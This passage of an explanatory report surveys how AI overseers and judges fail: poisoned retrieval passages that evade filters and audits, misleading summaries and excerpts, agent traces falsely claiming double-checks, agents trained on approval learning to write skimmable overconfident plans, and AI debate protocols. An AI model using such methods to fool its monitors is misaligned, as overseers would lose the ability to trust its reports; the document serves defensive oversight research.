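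These counts still include any mention of the target as a success, even in an answer that warns "one source claims X, but this seems unreliable". When a model judge counted only answers that endorsed the target, the total fell from 60 to 35 without a defence and from 60 to 11 with TrustRAG. By this measure, TrustRAG went from seeming useless to being the best of the three defences the researchers compared. They also read the 40 changed answers themselves. Of the 20 apparent preventions, 16 were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 apparent introductions were. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

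The judge, GPT-4o mini, adds uncertainty. Its labels for endorsement matched human labels in 64 of the 69 audited cases where it gave a definite answer, but it gave no definite answer in another 26. Fewer endorsements also don't guarantee useful answers. For 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not determine whether TrustRAG's answer was correct.

A simple instruction in the prompt to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the model's endorsements of the attacker's target from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions, so builders shouldn't assume that such a warning is harmless.

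A defence can also appear to work when tested with one planted passage but fail with several. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for an unusual spread or gap in the retrieval scores, with thresholds intended to flag 1% of clean views. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the detectors caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the answer contained the target. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out against genuine ones, but when planted passages fill the view, there are no genuine ones to compare them with.

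Refusals can also distort the attack success rate. Under the usual definition, a system that declines to answer has resisted the attack, so a defence can bring the rate close to zero by refusing most questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that none of the papers it reviews reports the share of refusals, though some report accuracy, which reveals it indirectly. A refusal may be a good outcome for an overseer if a person then takes over, but it can also be what the attacker wants. A rival of the drug company, for example, might be satisfied if the judge never confirms a true claim.

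### Filters can learn the test instead of the attack

The most direct defence is filtering, in which software gives each retrieved passage a suspicion score and removes those above a threshold. This assumes that planted text looks different from genuine text, and benchmarks can make that assumption seem safer than it is.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted passages that contained the target question word for word, and five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers couldn't tell how much genuine evidence the defence discarded.

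They then removed the copied question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of them. Their re-implementation of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19.1% of the planted passages before the change and 76.3% after it.

A filter can also remain good at ranking passages by suspicion while its decisions become useless. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a filter gives a random planted passage a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter on planted medical passages padded to the length of clean ones. Its AUROC was still 0.953, but the share of planted passages it missed at its chosen threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. The planted passages still tended to score above the clean ones, but nearly all fell below the threshold. With the threshold reset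 to allow 5% false positives, the filter missed 32.1%. A builder therefore needs the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the system will use.

ADMIT's passages are a harder test because they read like ordinary evidence. A fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 clean ones. The best anomaly detector tested distinguished planted passages from clean ones with 68% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

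False positives matter more for an overseer than for a chatbot, because a discarded passage may be the one that would have changed the overseer's verdict. The first stage of TrustRAG removes groups of similar passages without checking whether one contains important evidence, such as a correction to a drug trial. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, this stage discarded 24.4% of clean passages.

### Answer from each passage, then combine

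A different approach accepts that planted passages will get in and limits what each can do. RobustRAG, the system that Xiang and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups.
2. A model answers the question from each group without seeing the others.
3. In one version, software counts the keywords in these answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
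4. The model writes the final answer from the frequent keywords and never sees the passages again.

One planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group, so for some questions it is possible to calculate a minimum answer quality that holds whatever the attacker writes. RobustRAG was tested mainly with one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, it was 71% accurate without an attack, and 38% of answers were guaranteed to remain correct under the attack considered. Attack success in the tests fell from over 90% to roughly 10%.

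The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. It also requires several model calls, and reducing answers to keywords loses information, which *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) criticizes. The *ReliabilityRAG* system also answers from each passage separately, but then a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favor of passages that ranked higher in the search. A final model call uses the full text of those passages.

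Suppose the system retrieves five passages, and the largest sets without contradictions are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. It keeps the first because passage 3 ranks above passage 5. With ten passages, the system needs ten model calls for the separate answers and 45 pairwise comparisons before it generates the final answer. The main theorem covers attacks on at most a fifth of the passages and assumes a contradiction detector with a low error rate. Under those conditions, the probability that a planted passage survives shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages grows.

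Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as evidence of reliability because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. The right choice depends on the retriever. A high rank in a web search may reflect a site's reputation, but a high rank by vector similarity shows only that the text resembles the query, which is what an attacker tries to achieve.

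ADMIT plants up to five of ten passages, so it falls outside both sets of assumptions. Wu and colleagues tested a simple relative of these defences, in which GPT-4o judged the claim from each passage separately and the majority verdict won. Voting raised the attack's success by an average of 21.3 percentage points. They suggest this happened because a genuine passage alone often gives incomplete evidence, while each planted one is written to settle the claim. If five planted passages yield "refuted", three genuine ones yield "not enough information" and two yield "supported", the attacker wins the vote, even though the five genuine passages read together might have established that the claim was true. Voting over clusters of passages reduced the attack's success but didn't stop it.

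A builder should also check these methods on genuine passages that disagree. In the drug example, four genuine passages report the original benefit and two report the correction. If the system retrieves all six and the answers contradict each other, the largest consistent set is the four outdated passages, so the defence would remove the correction even without an attacker.

### Keep untrusted text away from the final judge

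A model can notice that its evidence is suspect and still act on it, much as the judges in Xu's experiments ruled one way on evidence they could see was mixed. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Cordon-MAS* by prompting a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious material. With that prompt, the model endorsed the planted claim on 24% of questions, down from 34%. In that 24%, it had detected contradictions while reasoning but endorsed the claim anyway.

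The proposed remedy is to control where information can flow. One model reads the retrieved documents and turns each factual claim into a short structured record. An auditor compares the records without seeing the documents, and a third component decides whether the approved records can answer the question. The model that writes the final answer sees only approved records, so persuasive wording or hidden instructions in a document can't reach it directly.

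The auditor gives each claim c a risk score

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c))

where I(c) measures how much removing the claim would change the answer, and S(c) is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects claims with a score above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. With support from half of the other documents, it scores 0.45 and passes.

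Across five question sets, this defence reduced average attack success to 2.1%, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% with RobustRAG. However, it answered only 60% of clean questions. It was right on about 49% of all clean questions, slightly below the undefended system's 53%, but wrong on only about 11%, compared with 47%. That may be a good tradeoff for an overseer if people can handle the cases it refuses, but otherwise two in five cases go unchecked.

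An attacker can supply the agreement that the auditor checks for. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that supported one another, the documents passed the audit 70.3% of the time. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by taking candidate answers from the first set of passages and searching again for evidence about each, excluding the original passages. But the second search uses the same pool, and they acknowledge that its results can also be poisoned.

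The formula can also lead the auditor to reject a correction and accept the claim it corrects. Suppose the auditor receives one claim from each of the six passages about hospital admissions, and every claim has an influence of 0.9. A claim that reports the correction agrees with one of the other five, so its risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, and the auditor rejects it. A claim that reports the original benefit agrees with three of the other five, so its risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, and the auditor accepts it.

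Few sources repeat a recent correction, and it would change the answer. The same is true of a planted claim, so counting agreement can't separate the two, but knowing who published each passage might. A notice from the journal that published the drug trial should outweigh four news stories that repeat the old figure, and also five anonymous pages that claim to confirm it. Shen and colleagues describe a version of their system that accepts a reliability weight for each document, which a builder could set by source. The attacker would then have to compromise a trusted source instead of publishing more pages. But if a model learns the weights, that model is another selector the builder has to trace.

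## Decide how much of the record a summary or excerpt may replace

Even when no outsider has planted anything in the pool, a judge usually gets an excerpt or a summary instead of the full record. An excerpt copies part of the record word for word, while a summary is new text written by a model.

The broadest measurements of what a judge can do without come from Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho. In RAGTruth, one of the seven public benchmarks they used, human annotators had marked the errors in answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of three judges, reached an F1 of 0.217 without the passages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model at a tenth of the price or less, reached 0.336 with them. Without the passages, the judges both missed errors and flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained none.

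Complaints like these do more damage when a system acts on them. IFEval is a collection of prompts whose requirements a program can check. In one test, models' responses met 84% of the requirements. A judge that saw only the responses listed their faults, and the models used the list to revise them. The revisions fixed 90 requirements but broke 331, and the share met fell to 70%. When the models were told to revise without a list, the share rose from 84% to 87%.

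This judge was given neither the prompt nor the requirements, which made its job unusually hard. In a more realistic version, it was given the user's request but not the requirements, and the pass rate still fell by 8 percentage points. The evidence that a missing source does harm is weaker. On question answering, acting on reports from a judge that was given the question but not the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but telling the model to revise without any report lowered it by 3.0. With a second judge, the loss was 7.3 points.

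### When a tenth of the source is enough

A judge may not need the whole source, however. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. They compared this with several other ways of presenting the same material.

| What the judge received | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
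|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The closest 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The source without that 11% | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many |
| Full source, numbered, with a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph of claims and evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

The judge kept 98% of its recall (the share of marked errors it found) with the excerpt, but it also kept 94% with the source without the excerpt's sentences. High recall is weak evidence here, because a judge that flags nearly everything as an error will find most errors whatever it reads, as the last row shows. False alarms are more informative. They rose only slightly with the excerpt and nearly tripled without its sentences, so the excerpt carried most of what the judge needed to recognise correct claims.

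The small rise in false alarms made the excerpt miss the target that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. Their results met only 32 of the 81 such targets they tested, and went in the predicted direction for 50. The excerpt test was also a single run with one judge on one dataset, so the 11% figure is too weakly supported to use in a design.

The result also depends on how the sentences were chosen. The selection rule picked sentences similar to the claims and was not rewarded for the judge's verdict. A sentence that contradicts a claim is usually about the same subject, so this rule tends to include it. A retriever tuned on the judge's scores could leave that sentence out of an equally short excerpt. The experiment didn't test such a retriever, so it can't show that a short excerpt is safe when it has been optimized for approval.

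Even a neutral rule for choosing excerpts can miss a correction that is worded differently from the claim. And when the report leaves something out, there is no claim for the rule to start from.

### A correct summary can still mislead

Summaries can also cause errors when every word in them is true. On FRANK, a collection of news summaries with sentence-by-sentence accuracy labels, access to the article raised the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that were right, from 0.544 to 0.739. When Kumar and colleagues then placed a correct, human-written summary beside the article, precision fell to 0.579, losing 82% of the gain. The judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had only the article.

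Their explanation is that comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, so the judge relied on the summary and treated anything it didn't mention as unsupported. They didn't test this separately, but it fits the pattern of false alarms and the reversal of the effect on questions with a single right answer. On those questions, a judge with the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge with the source material.

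If a summary of the drug report's sources covers only the main result, it could therefore make the judge doubt a true sentence about side effects. Providing the sources alongside the summary may not help if the judge mostly reads the summary.

In another test, the judge had to restate the source in its own words before ruling. On long documents, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though an automatic check rated the restatements as largely faithful. Accuracy was lower still in a control where the judge restated the grading instructions, so some of the loss may come from the extra writing step rather than missing information. On short question-answering items, restating the source made almost no difference. A builder has little reason to expect that restating the evidence first will help a judge, and quoting it is safer.

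### Summaries trained on a reader's approval

Sometimes the record is too long to quote, and a model has to summarise it. What the model leaves out depends largely on what its developers rewarded.

The most obvious reward is a reader's approval. In an early large test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Software cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each step, people compared two candidate summaries of the same input, and training favoured the kind they preferred. They didn't have to read the book, which made each comparison of whole-book summaries more than 50 times cheaper.

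The results were impressive for 2021, with about 5% of the summaries matching human quality, but the summaries often left out important details. The model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his election in 2008, while the best human summary also covers his childhood, marriage and time in the Senate.

The training set-up made such omissions hard to correct. Someone comparing two summaries of summaries can't tell what the lower level dropped. Training also treated each step as a separate task and passed no reward between levels, so a chunk summary wasn't penalised for omitting a clue that turned out to matter 300 pages later. These losses compound with each round of summarising. A long book might go through four rounds, and an important detail with an 80% chance of surviving each round would have a 41% chance of reaching the final summary.

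The tree of summaries makes it easier to check what the final text contains, since a person can trace a stated fact back to the original passage, but they can't trace a fact that the text omits.

### Summaries trained to restore the original

A reward can also test the summary against the record instead of asking whether a reader likes it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a small model to compress the histories of search and coding agents. Training worked as follows:

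1. The summariser reads the old part of an agent's history and writes a summary.
2. Software divides that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A frozen model reads the summary and the visible blocks, and tries to write out the hidden ones.
4. A judge scores each attempt for recall r (how much of the hidden block it recovered) and precision p (how much of what it wrote was really there).

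The reward for a summary S is

R(S) = Q(S) − λ · |S| / L_max

where Q is the average of r + p over the hidden blocks, |S| is the length of the summary, L_max is the maximum length and λ sets how much length costs. The reward does not depend on whether anyone approves of the agent's work, so a summariser trained this way has no incentive to make that work look good.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model with a reward from a judge of the summary's overall quality. Higher scores are better.

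| Summariser | Web search | Coding | Memory questions, all | Memory questions about updated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Reward from a judge of the summary | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Reward for reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| None (the agent keeps its full history) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Reconstruction did best in three columns, but the judge's reward did best by a wide margin in the last, which covers updated facts. Zhang and colleagues overlook that result when they say that reconstruction consistently performed best. It matters for oversight because a correction to a drug trial is an updated fact. On memory questions overall, though, training with the judge's reward was worse than no training. Even the best summariser answered only 47% of the memory questions, compared with 77% from the full history (bottom row).

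The reward formula explains part of the weakness. Suppose the history has 32 blocks and the correction is one sentence that makes up 5% of a block. Software hides 16 blocks. If the correction's block is among them, leaving the sentence out of the summary lowers recall on that block by about 0.05 and Q by about 0.003, on a scale that goes up to 2. If the block stays visible, the omission carries no penalty. Training compares eight summaries of the same history, and larger differences among them can easily obscure one this small. The reward weights text by length, so a sentence that reverses the verdict counts for about as much as any other sentence of its length.

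### Summaries trained to leave the next steps unchanged

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, reward a summary for letting another model continue as if it had the full text. A frozen model works on a maths problem or puzzle for 4,096 tokens, then writes eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each. A summariser condenses the first stretch of work. For every token in the continuations, software computes

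Δ = log P(token | summary) − log P(token | full text)

If the frozen model gave a token a probability of 0.8 after the full text but 0.2 after the summary, Δ is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The reward is a weighted average of these differences. It counts positive values as zero, so that a gain on one token can't hide a loss on another. (The summariser always passes on the last 128 tokens of the work verbatim.)

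Cao and Xie weight the tokens because a plain average strongly favoured copying the last part of the text. Recent text is the best guide to the next few words, but the model may need older results later. They therefore give more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from the full text than from its last part alone. They also penalise summaries that run into the length limit.

Summaries written after this training gave the frozen model higher accuracy than summaries written before it in all nine main comparisons, by up to 12 percentage points. They also became much more truthful. Across five settings, the share of summary items that were absent from the source or inconsistent with it fell from 3–32% to 1–16%. The share of source items that the summaries kept rose only from 22–53% to 24–59%, so even in the best setting they left out about four items in ten. Many of the omitted items may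 not have mattered for solving the problem, but an overseer might need some of them.

On competition maths problems, training a summariser only to stay under the length limit lowered the frozen model's accuracy to 48.1%, from 55.3% with the untrained summariser. The median summary after this training was 139 tokens. Accuracy was 59.3% with a summariser trained on the full reward.

For oversight, the larger gap is that a summary can earn full reward while omitting what the frozen model itself overlooks, which is what an overseer most needs to see. Suppose a research agent has read the correction to the drug trial, forgotten it, and is about to write up the original figure. A summary without the correction would still allow that continuation to be predicted perfectly, so it would earn full reward. The reward also gives no credit for keeping anything the agent won't use within the next 1,024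 tokens, such as a failed test that it never returns to.

A builder could replace the frozen model with the judge and reward summaries that lead it to the same verdict as the full record. This would penalise dropping the correction if the judge takes the correction into account, but it requires a judge that can read the full record during training, and it preserves any mistakes that judge makes. *SumOne* and Cao and Xie's paper both measure how well an agent continues its own task and don't test an overseer, so their scores are little evidence of whether someone could catch the agent's errors from the summary.

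### Judges overlook omissions unless someone asks

Omissions are hard to catch even when the judge has the complete record. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 simulated cloud-computing accounts, each with two planted security problems. Three judges received the full inventory of each account and a report on its weaknesses. When the researchers asked only for an overall verdict, the judges passed 75% to 100% of the reports that missed one of the planted problems. There were few such reports, but the judges plainly weren't checking for omissions.

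One set of grading questions, which a model had revised after seeing labelled examples, asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. With that question, the judge caught every report that omitted a problem the question writers hadn't anticipated. Asgari and colleagues then had models review the questions for ambiguity and gaps. The models deleted the question about other weaknesses as too vague, and the judge then caught only between 8% and 25% of such reports. In total, the reviews deleted 186 questions, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other question caught and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report.

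A builder should therefore ask explicitly about completeness and prevent automatic editing from changing that question. The judge also needs something to compare the report with, such as the inventory these judges had. If a judge reads only a summary, one option is to have ordinary software produce a short index of the whole record, with one line giving each item's title, source and date. For the 200 drug passages, this might take 4,000 tokens. The judge could then find an entry called "Erratum" that the summary never mentions and ask for the text.

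### Accounts of the work can make judges too suspicious

Developers often give an overseer the agent's own account of how it reached its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this account a procedural trace and tests whether it makes model overseers too ready to accept the agent's answer. Five models judged restaurant recommendations on 19 items, producing 4,551 usable judgments. Each user had several requirements, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. The review that exposed the failure was always shown, and only the trace and the labels on the reviews varied.

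The overseers caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations without a trace and 100% with the most elaborate traces, even when the trace included a false claim that the failed requirement had been double-checked. But with traces, they also rejected more good recommendations. When the reviews omitted the restaurant's name, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. The researchers calculated that adding the detailed trace would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

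The effect varied considerably by model. For Qwen3-Next-80B, false alarms rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one, while for two Claude Opus models they rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. Qwen3-Next-80B was also almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have caught its mistakes.

About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint from the overseer that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated this complaint and, with the most elaborate trace, cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models. In those models, however, longer traces still led to more false alarms. Each passage in an excerpt should therefore keep its source and subject. In the drug example, "the figure was revised downwards" is of little use unless the excerpt identifies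 the trial. Requiring a citation for each complaint, which reduced false alarms in the RAGTruth test, also depends on such labels.

These results don't show that a trace can safely replace the evidence, because the overseers could always see the review that contradicted the trace. Chen and colleagues leave the study of concealed errors to later work. Their traces were also templates that asserted careful checking, not records of real steps. A real log of tool calls can reveal an error that isn't visible in the final answer, but if an agent merely says it checked its sources, the judge still has to verify that.

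The traces were also the same for every overseer, and nobody had optimized them to win approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training for approval would change them. People who supervise agents get tired, and a tired person may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If developers count these approvals as success and train on them, agents could learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then be even less likely to check carefully, and their next approvals would be worse evidence that the plans are sound.

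This is an argument, not a measured result. The *SumOne* comparison gives it limited support because the judge's reward hurt memory overall, but that judge was a model, and it rated summaries rather than approving an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing it more directly by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. They also suggest planting known errors in the output to see whether the overseer still catches them, and comparing the agent's summaries with the raw action logs.

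## Let two opposing sides choose the evidence

An excerpt or summary usually comes from a single selector, so nobody tells the judge what was left out. Debate adds a second selector with the opposite interest. In the drug example, one model could defend the report and another could attack it, both choosing from the same 200 passages. The trial's correction is the strongest passage against the report, so the attacker gains by showing it, even though the defender would lose by doing so.

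*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples shows how a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but can't test a million. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds there is one number left, which the judge tests. The judge sees only a tiny part of the calculation,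 but that part contains the error because Bob chose it.

### True pixels chosen by opponents

Irving and colleagues tried the game on the MNIST digits. They first trained a judge to name a digit from four or six of its nonzero pixels, picked at random, and then froze the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, so the dishonest debater could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

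A search program played both sides. It tried all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them worked. The debate columns below give the share of images on which the honest debater won.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

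The judge favors the right digit far more often than before, even though it sees no more pixels and a liar picks half of them. A private code between the judge and the debaters can't explain this, because the judge was trained on random pixels and never with the debaters.

The last two columns show why commitment matters. Without it, the liar wins whenever the judge names any wrong digit. It can reveal pixels that suggest an 8, then switch to pixels that suggest a 3 once the honest debater has shown a pixel that rules out an 8. A liar that has committed to the 8 can't switch, so the honest debater needs only pixels that distinguish the real digit from an 8. Commitment also made the order of moves less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

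A builder can copy this rule by requiring the model that attacks the drug report to name the claim it disputes and state the right figure before either side shows a passage. Otherwise, the model can respond to every good answer with a new complaint.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept an honest debater from disproving the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink. The same problem could arise with text if debaters may only quote passages. Sometimes the best evidence is that a search of the whole record found nothing, and a debater needs some way to show that to the judge.

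### When the truth wins, and when it loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the digit game into a general model called feature debate. The world is a list of features w₁, w₂ and so on, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features, which is also between 0 and 1. The debaters know the whole list and give answers a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing true features until each has revealed N. The judge forms a final estimate f̂, and the first debater's payoff is

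|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

The second debater gets the negative of this. If the answers were 1 and 0 and the judge ends at 0.8, the first debater gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The judge updates correctly on each feature but doesn't consider that a debater chose it, much like the naive judge in the pool-size example.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them, whatever the opponent does, so a debater gains nothing by giving a false answer. This guarantee fails once the answer depends on N + 1 features, and in the worst case the error is as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this happens.

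Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a report is right only if all ten of its figures are right, and the judge gives each unchecked figure an even chance of being right. The defender uses its five turns to confirm five figures, while the attacker spends its turns on irrelevant matters. The judge's estimate that the whole report is right ends at 1/2⁵, or about 3%, even if every figure is correct. Commitment removes this problem because the attacker has to name a wrong figure, which narrows the dispute to that figure.

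Other debates are unstable. If each new feature can reverse the answer, the judge may side with whoever spoke last or stay undecided until the final feature appears.

A dishonest debater can also stall. The attacker might reveal that one hospital withdrew from the drug trial, which sounds serious. The defender then has to use a turn to show that the analysis had already excluded that hospital. With enough such distractions, the defender runs out of time before getting to the main evidence.

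Debate is also little help when both sides have plenty of similar evidence. In the earlier pool of 20 passages, each passage supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. If each side shows three passages, the judge sees three for and three against 96% of the time when the claim is true, and more than 99% of the time when it is false. A judge who takes the passages at face value then gives the claim a 40% chance of being true, and one who understands the selection gives it 49%. This is better than a single selector, which could get a naive judge to accept nearly every false claim, but the judge still learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true. The reason is that, in Kovařík and Carey's formula for independent evidence, the judge's error depends on how much evidence each side has left when the debate ends. Debate works best when one item outweighs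 the others, as the correction does. When the answer depends on how many passages support the claim, someone has to count them.

They also suggest checking the result by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If optimal debaters leave the judge at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, the error is at least half the gap, or 20 points. But the error can be large even when the gap is small. In the pool of 20, for example, the order makes no difference and the judge still learns almost nothing.

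Both the digit game and feature debate assume that debaters can find the decisive evidence. Bob could defeat Alice's prime count because he could tell which half was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments in which neither side can find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, divides its possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her thousand statements is false, but finding out which one may take more computing power than anyone has.

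Under the protocol, Bob doesn't have to identify the false statement. He gives a probability for each statement, and Alice gains only by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she can't tell which statement is false either, she can't gain. This is a theoretical fix for long chains of reasoning. A missing correction is easier to handle because a debater with a search tool can look for it.

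### Judges who had not read the text

In the first experiments with people, opposing arguments didn't improve accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed participants one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long text they hadn't read in full. The group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but participants still did about as well without any arguments.

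*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with stronger debaters and a longer exchange. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The judge saw only the short extracts that debaters quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues before the judge and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer.

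Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with language models as debaters. They told judges to trust only verified quotations, which software had checked against the story and marked. Software marked all other quotations unverified. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question alone |
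|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The errors that Michael and colleagues found illustrate what a selector can do. Human consultants who had to defend a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, but judges did better with the debaters' smaller share, part of which an opponent had chosen.

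In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These shares are rough because each format produced only about 25 mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round after the first, and again whenever they change their minds.

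GPT-4 did worse as a debater for similar reasons. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. This made consultancy look safer than it would with better models, which would defend wrong answers more convincingly.

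Both positive studies relied on two features. The judges didn't have the text, so the debaters had something to tell them, and the quotations could be checked, so a debater couldn't make up evidence. Irving and colleagues had required the second feature from the outset, saying that debate works only if what debaters reveal can't be a lie. A word-for-word check enforces this for a story, because the text is the only authority on what happens in it. For the drug report, the check would confirm only that a passage is in the pool, so it would also accept a passage that an outsider had planted there.

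Verified quotations can also mislead by stopping too early. A debater could quote the sentence that reports a large benefit and leave out the next one, which limits the benefit to patients over 70. The opponent in a debate can quote that next sentence, whereas in consultancy the judge would have to suspect the omission and ask about it.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when developers optimize for the judge's approval. They generated many versions of each argument and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

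This is the best evidence that opposition changes how optimization pressure affects a selected view. But choosing among 16 drafts applies much less pressure than training a model over thousands of rounds, and the stories were short enough for every debater to read in full.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) goes further by training debaters against copies of themselves. It also separates two things a debate provides, evidence from both sides and the chance to reply. In its "double consultancy" setup, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two advocates don't respond to each other.

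| Questions | Debate | Double consultancy | Single consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 82.2% | 73.5% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 62.0% | 56.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of the advantage over a single consultant on easy questions, and a little over half on hard ones. So most of the benefit came from letting the second side select evidence too, and replies mattered more on hard questions.

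### Human judges in 2026

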